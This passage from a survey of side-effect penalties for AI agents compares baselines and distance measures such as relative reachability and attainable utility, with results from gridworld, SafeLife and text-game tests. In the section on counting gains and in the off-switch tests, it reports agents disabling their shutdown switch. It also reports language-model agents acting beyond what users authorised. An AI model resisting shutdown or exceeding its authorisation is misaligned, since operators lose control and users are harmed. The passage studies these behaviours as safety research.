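Part of the difficulty is that researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default. This need not be safe, they argued, because an agent that does nothing does not cause the bad outcomes that follow. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to represent safe conduct. The first view gives the right result in the sushi example, where the customer would have eaten the sushi without the agent. It is much less convincing when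 the agent is already driving a car, because doing nothing is then bad driving. Li and Shi advise designers to penalise harmful actions and never omissions, but that would exempt an agent that fails to brake.

Some recent work still assumes that a cautious action is always available. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) makes this assumption in the penalty it uses to let weaker AI systems restrain a stronger one.

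### A safe policy or another treatment

One alternative is to compare the agent with a policy that experts consider safe. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. For the car, the safe policy might be to follow the road or to brake. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy takes time and is not always possible.

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, used this approach for a simulated rover and a tractor-trailer. They assumed someone could supply a default policy that avoids accidents where possible and otherwise makes them less severe, for example by braking before a collision. The agent is responsible only for damage beyond what the default policy would have caused in the same circumstances. It therefore receives no penalty for an accident that braking would not have prevented or made less severe.

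Vaskov and colleagues compare the agent's policy with the default policy case by case, because comparing averages can miss harm. Suppose a road is equally likely to be dry or icy. The agent's policy causes damage of 10 on a dry road and none on an icy one, while the default policy does the reverse. Both cause 5 on average, so comparing averages would show no harm. But on the dry road the agent causes 10 more than the default would have, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 10 = 5. To calculate this, they first infer from what happened how slippery the road was, and then simulate the default policy on the same road.

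*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies a similar idea to medicine, where the comparison can be another treatment. It subtracts β times an action's harm rate from the action's outcome. The harm rate is the proportion of people who would have done better under a reference action, which a designer can choose in advance or take from an existing policy that doctors could follow.

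In one example, four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two times. Giving everyone surgery both times produces a total benefit of 30, but each time half the patients do worse than they would have done on medication. Giving everyone surgery first and medication second reduces the total to 29 and the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4. If β is the weight on harm and later benefits are not discounted, the policies score 7.5 − β and 7.25 − 0.5β per patient. The second is better if β is above 0.5.

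Both treatments are available, so the reference action can be performed. But no patient can receive both at the same time, so nobody can observe the harm directly. Suppose surgery and medication each cure half the patients. Compared with medication, surgery harms nobody if both cure the same half, but it harms half the patients if they cure opposite halves. We cannot learn which is true from the separate success rates of the two treatments.

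Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming a correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, then checking how much the results depend on it. They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, using one of four drug combinations as the reference. When harm was ignored, the learned policy had an average outcome of 6.063 and an estimated harm rate of 0.268. With β = 5, the harm rate fell to between 0.081 and 0.113 and the average outcome to between 5.085 and 5.246, depending on the assumed correlation. The method reduced estimated harm under every correlation they tried, but the choice of reference still matters, because a treatment that looks harmless compared with a poor reference may look harmful compared with a better one.

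### Expectations and handing over to a human

The comparison can also be with a default level of utility instead of a default action, an approach Vaskov and colleagues attribute to Beckers and colleagues (2022). A designer might set the level at what the people affected had reason to expect. A passenger expects to arrive safely, so a crash would count as harm even if it resulted from the null action. But this requires a way to decide which expectations are reasonable. A company with a poor safety record, for example, should not be able to excuse an accident on the grounds that people already had low expectations of it. For vehicles, Vaskov and colleagues prefer a default policy, because in practice a designer would have to calculate the default utility from what the vehicle can do.

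Another possible baseline is an agent that always hands over to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) attributes this baseline to a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, for a setting in which the agent can delegate to a human at every step. The baseline assumes that a competent person is ready to take over each time. Handing over control half a second before a bend may be no safer than doing nothing.

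Marklund and colleagues return to a world without the AI, but use it to judge how well an agent performs, not to penalise its actions. Their baseline value is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. They add a separate rule to the model for how the world changes without the agent, including what people go on to do, rather than representing the agent's absence as one of its actions.

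To define a catastrophe, they add a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with human preferences. A uniformly random arrangement of blocks in the computer game Minecraft is an example, since it would almost certainly contain none of the buildings a player wanted. An agent's performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η if

*V* ≤ η · *V*(unrelated) + (1 − η) · *V*(no agent).

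In one of their examples, the value without the agent is about 7.8 and the unrelated value is 0. A performance of 3.9 or less is then catastrophic to degree 0.5. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the state that people had already reached, and the other 3.7 comes from improvements they would go on to make. An AI that only kept everything as it was would therefore do worse than no AI.

This also gives a more sensible comparison for the car, because a world without the agent need not contain a moving car with no driver. A person might be driving it, it might have stayed in the garage, or its owner might have bought a different company's system. The agent cannot bring about any of these once it is driving at speed, and whether it has done harm may depend on which of them the designer has in mind.

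## Measuring how far an AI agent has departed from the baseline

A penalty for side effects needs a measure of distance as well as a baseline. Physical differences make a poor measure, because almost any action eventually moves a great deal of matter. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions push the Earth very slightly to one side, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human being would be trivial in comparison if the measure were the mass displaced.

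A designer could instead list the features that matter, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, but the list might need billions of entries. The main measures don't need such a list because they are based on how an action changes the agent's own abilities. Breaking a vase counts as a large change because the agent can no longer put flowers in it, even if nobody will ever ask it to.

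These measures involve unperformed acts beyond those already in the baseline. To compare the actual state with the baseline, the designer has to work out what the agent could achieve from each state if it pursued goals that it will never pursue.

### Unreachability and relative reachability

The simplest measure is how hard it would be for the agent to get from the actual state to the baseline state. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues defined the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* as

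R(*x*, *y*) = max E(γ^*N*),

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over every policy the agent could follow. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes slower routes count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the agent needs ten steps, the reachability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If the agent can never get there, it is 0.

The unreachability of the baseline state *s*′ from the actual state *s* is then

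*d*(*s*, *s*′) = 1 − R(*s*, *s*′).

An agent that could restore the baseline in ten steps is at a distance of about 0.10 from it. If γ is 1, only irreversible changes count toward the distance.

Unreachability treats all irreversible changes alike. An agent that breaks an egg to make an omelet is already at the maximum distance of 1, so the penalty gives it no further reason not to set the kitchen on fire, as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Their earlier paper had proposed relative reachability to fix this. It covers every state the agent might try to reach, not just the baseline:

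*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*n*) Σ max(R(*s*′, *x*) − R(*s*, *x*), 0),

where the sum runs over all *n* possible states *x*. Each term is the amount by which *x* has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline. If *x* has become easier to reach, the term is 0.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or broken, and nothing else about the room matters, so there are eight possible states. The agent can break a vase but cannot repair one, so it can reach all eight states only while all three vases are whole. With γ at 1 and a baseline in which all three are whole, the distances are as follows.

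| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |

Relative reachability gives the agent a reason to spare the second and third vases, but each broken vase adds only half as much to the distance as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking ten would bring the distance to 0.999, and breaking the other ninety would add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people value, which could reduce this problem if someone supplied the weights.

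### The future-task reward

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. They reward the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. The extra reward in state *s* is

β · D(*s*) · Σ F(*i*) · V*ᵢ*(*s*),

where F(*i*) is the probability that the next task is *i*, and V*ᵢ*(*s*) is the expected value of γ^*N* if the agent needs *N* steps to complete that task from *s*. D(*s*) is 1 if the current task is over and 1 − γ otherwise. Each task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

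This version has no baseline, so it gives the agent a reason to take the customer's sushi, which some future tasks involve. To remove that incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy so far and then starts on the same future task. The first agent collects the reward only when both have finished, so V*ᵢ* becomes the expected value of

γ^max(*N*, *N*′),

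where *N*′ is the number of steps the second agent needs. The second agent arrives after the customer has eaten the sushi and can never complete a task that involves it. The first agent therefore gains nothing by saving it.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the second agent needs five steps. The first agent gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, whether it needs five steps or three. If the second agent needs three steps and the first needs five, the first still gets 0.59, although it could have had 0.9³, or about 0.73, by following the baseline. The difference of 0.14 is the loss that relative reachability would record for that state. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods create the same incentives when nothing happens by chance. They prove that the future-task reward then gives no incentive to interfere, but leave open how to extend this result to environments that involve chance.

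### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the ability to reach states with the ability to collect rewards. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. In its averaged form, the distance is

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*n*) Σ |V*ᵢ*(*s*′) − V*ᵢ*(*s*)|,

where *n* is the number of auxiliary goals and V*ᵢ*(*s*) is now the attainable utility of goal *i*, meaning the most reward the agent could expect from *s* if it pursued only that goal. The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues call a penalty of this kind attainable utility preservation.

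Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the agent is comparing an action with the null action.

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable after the null action | Attainable after the action | Change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 1.33 | 1 |

Now suppose that doing nothing leads to a crash, after which the agent could achieve none of these goals. The values after the null action are all 0, while the values after the action are the same as before. The average change rises to (4 + 6 + 0) / 3 = 3.33, and the average loss falls to 0. As with the car approaching a bend, a penalty based on the average change can make the agent let the crash happen.

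The 2019 version divides the total change by the total attainable after the null action, so that the units of the auxiliary goals do not matter, but this makes the problem worse. In the original example, the result is 4/12 = 0.33. If the crash left the agent able to get 0.1 on each goal, the result would be 9.9/0.3 = 33, and if it left exactly 0 on each, the formula would be undefined. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, which avoids dividing by a value that a crash has reduced to zero or close to it.

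### Why some measures count gains

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more able to do things, in order to discourage it from preventing its own shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it disables the switch. It could achieve nothing once off, so disabling the switch increases its attainable utility for almost every goal. A measure that counts only losses in attainable utility does not penalise this, but one that also counts gains penalises it heavily.

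The same arithmetic causes the trouble with the crash. In both cases, the null action reduces every attainable value to 0, while the other action preserves some of them. The formula cannot distinguish an agent that keeps a car on the road from one that stops its operators from switching it off. To encourage the first and discourage the second, a designer has to use a different baseline or supply more information.

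| Measure | Effect of lost abilities | Effect of gained abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Penalty, but only for the ability to return to the baseline | None |
| Relative reachability | Penalty | None |
| Future-task reward without a baseline | Less reward | More reward |
| Future-task reward with a baseline | Less reward | None |
| Attainable utility | Penalty | Penalty |

Designers can change this choice without changing the rest of the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and attainable utility both ways in 2018.

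### Gridworld tests

Those tests used gridworlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues combined each measure with three baselines: the starting state, inaction from the start and inaction from the previous step. They ran each combination 20 times and scored the agent's behaviour from 0 to 1 on a scale hidden from the agent.

In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it somewhere it can still be moved. Both pushes are strictly irreversible, because even if the agent moves the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of it. The unreachability measure scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

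The results for the sushi and the vase on conveyor belts depended more on the baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, relative reachability and attainable utility made the agent take the sushi. Unreachability did not, but only because the moving belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did. When the baseline was inaction from the start, most versions made the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Relative reachability with γ at 1 was an exception, because it does not penalise taking the vase off the belt, an action the agent can reverse. When the baseline was inaction from the previous step, no measure caused either problem.

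Krakovna and colleagues chose β for each combination by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the hidden scale. A designer outside a test has no such scale, so these results show how a penalty performs when its weight is well chosen.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. All the agents in this table except the ordinary one, which had no penalty, could simulate the effects of their actions several steps ahead.

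| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the previous step | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
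| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Attainable utility and relative reachability also differed in their baselines and in whether they counted gains, so the table does not show that attainable utility is the better measure. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and counted gains too. The 2018 study partly supports this. With inaction from the start as the baseline, agents under both measures disabled the off-switch when only losses counted and left it alone when gains counted too.

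The two studies had different results when the starting state was the baseline. In the 2018 study by Krakovna and colleagues, every penalty with that baseline stopped the agent from disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues found that the attainable utility penalty did so only when its weight was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight for each penalty, which may explain the difference.

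A simpler version of attainable utility failed the off-switch test because of the second layer of unperformed acts. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still running, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With γ at 0.996, disabling it now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because an agent pursuing this goal would disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, so the penalty is tiny. It becomes large only if the designer assumes that the agent would keep doing nothing until its operators switched it off.

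In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues compared the future-task reward with a reward for being able to return to the starting state and with no extra reward. In the hardest gridworld that an exact calculation could handle, the agent had to collect two coins without pushing two boxes into places from which it could not move them. The future-task agent caused no side effects, while the other two agents each caused two per attempt. Collecting a coin already made the starting state unreachable, so trapping the boxes did not reduce the reward for being able to return any further. In the sushi test, the future-task agent took the sushi every time unless it had a baseline, which confirmed that it needed one.

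With three coins and three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent using a neural network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. With two boxes, it caused 0.53, while the agent using the exact method caused none. Relative reachability has a similar problem because it compares every pair of states. A gridworld with 1,000 states has about a million ordered pairs, while attainable utility needs one set of values for each auxiliary goal.

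### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a larger test. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, but none for sparing green patterns, which it can disrupt just by walking past. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent. The paper concluded that both relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before they could be used in environments like this.

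*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility to four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. The researchers had an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a neural network to compress what it had seen into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make this number high, and it was not designed to relate to green cells. The agent trained on this goal for a million steps, then on the real task with the penalty.

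| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The results are encouraging for such an arbitrary goal. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so almost any goal can serve as a warning. But in a separate set of runs on the first task, the penalty left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Four or eight auxiliary goals also worked less well than one, and the researchers could not explain why. In the main comparison, they tested the agents only in their training environments.

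A much simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, protected green cells better in two of the three tasks where no new cells appeared at random. However, the agent consistently earned less reward with this penalty. When new cells did appear, it usually earned none, because it was penalized for changes it had not made.

### Tests since 2025

Researchers seem to have published few tests of these measures since 2025, and fewer still on agents built on language models. The closest is the method of Overman and Bayati, which keeps the form of attainable utility but replaces the attainable values with scores from other AI systems, called overseers. The penalty for an action is

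Σ |q*ᵢ*(action) − q*ᵢ*(baseline action)|,

where q*ᵢ* is the score from overseer *i*. This removes the second layer of unperformed acts. Nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve by pursuing other goals, because the overseers simply rate the action and the baseline action. The method also adjusts the weight of the penalty as it goes, raising it after a violation and lowering it otherwise, to keep violations near a rate that the designer chooses.

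The test used text adventure games in which a language model chooses among about five actions at each step. Five weaker models scored the actions for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and loyalty. The games have no null action, so the baseline was whichever available action involved the fewest ethical violations. Only violations beyond that minimum counted against the agent.

| Target rate in one game | Violation rate | Game reward |
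|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

In a second game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. The method also reduced how often a coding agent instructed to insert security flaws got them accepted.

Overman and Bayati compared their adjustable weight with a fixed one in a gridworld where an agent can harm wildlife, which is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, the agent with the adjustable weight did less harm than the one with the fixed weight (61 compared with 88). In winter it did more harm (55 compared with 19) but visited 36 squares instead of 19. They consider the extra harm in winter acceptable in exchange for more exploration. Across both seasons, though, the adjustable weight led to slightly more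 harm (116 compared with 107).

Other recent work on language models judges side effects without a distance measure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked whether each action fell within what the user had authorised. Violations occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. Violation rates differed by a factor of up to 4.7 between models that completed similar numbers of tasks. Relative reachability would be a poor substitute for this check, because sending an email is irreversible whether it goes to the right person or the wrong one.

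Reversibility is still useful here. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard called POLAR that blocks language-model agents from taking actions that are hard to reverse. The guard resembles unreachability, and it would have the same problem if it blocked irreversible actions that the task required, such as breaking eggs to make an omelet.

### Good changes and chaotic surroundings

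Distance measures treat good and bad changes alike unless someone specifies which are which. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that makes a small amount of toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of oxygen. Changing β does not help, because the AI shuts the plant down if β is high and still prefers the toxic process if β is low.

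*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an experimental example, using a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child trapped inside. In one layout, the vat stood on the shortest route to the agent's goal. An agent with only the task reward smashed it to get past, and so rescued the person in 98.7% of attempts. Adding a side-effect penalty based on random rewards reduced the rescue rate to 0.3%. Adding a reward for helping others then raised it to 99.8%.

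Counting only losses would not necessarily have saved the person, because smashing the vat is a loss. The overseers' scores do not solve the problem either, because an action rated three points more honest than the baseline receives the same penalty as one rated three points less honest. Lindner and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary goals that reflect which changes people value. But impact measures were meant to spare designers from specifying this, and a designer can get these goals wrong as easily as the original reward.

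Another objection is that small actions can have large and unpredictable effects, as with the breakfast that swings an election. Measuring abilities helps if the auxiliary goals are broad, because a slight change in the weather rarely affects whether a robot can clean a floor. It helps much less if there is a goal for every exact state of the world, because different weather leads to different exact states. Lindner and colleagues doubt that designers can rely on broad descriptions, because a more capable system may adopt finer ones to improve its predictions. In SafeLife, the penalty reduced side effects even though the patterns are chaotic, which gives some reason for optimism.

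The weight of the penalty is also hard to choose. In SafeLife, a final weight of 0.1 worked, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values stopped it from moving. A designer might start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm. Overman and Bayati's method finds the weight automatically, but it learns from violations after they happen, which they acknowledge makes it less suitable for preventing very rare catastrophes.

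Finally, measures based on the agent's own abilities can miss power held by other systems, as Naiff and Goel note. They can also miss distant damage. Turner and colleagues accept that distant effects may not change the attainable values. For example, a factory robot that poisons a river downstream may still be able to do everything it could do before.
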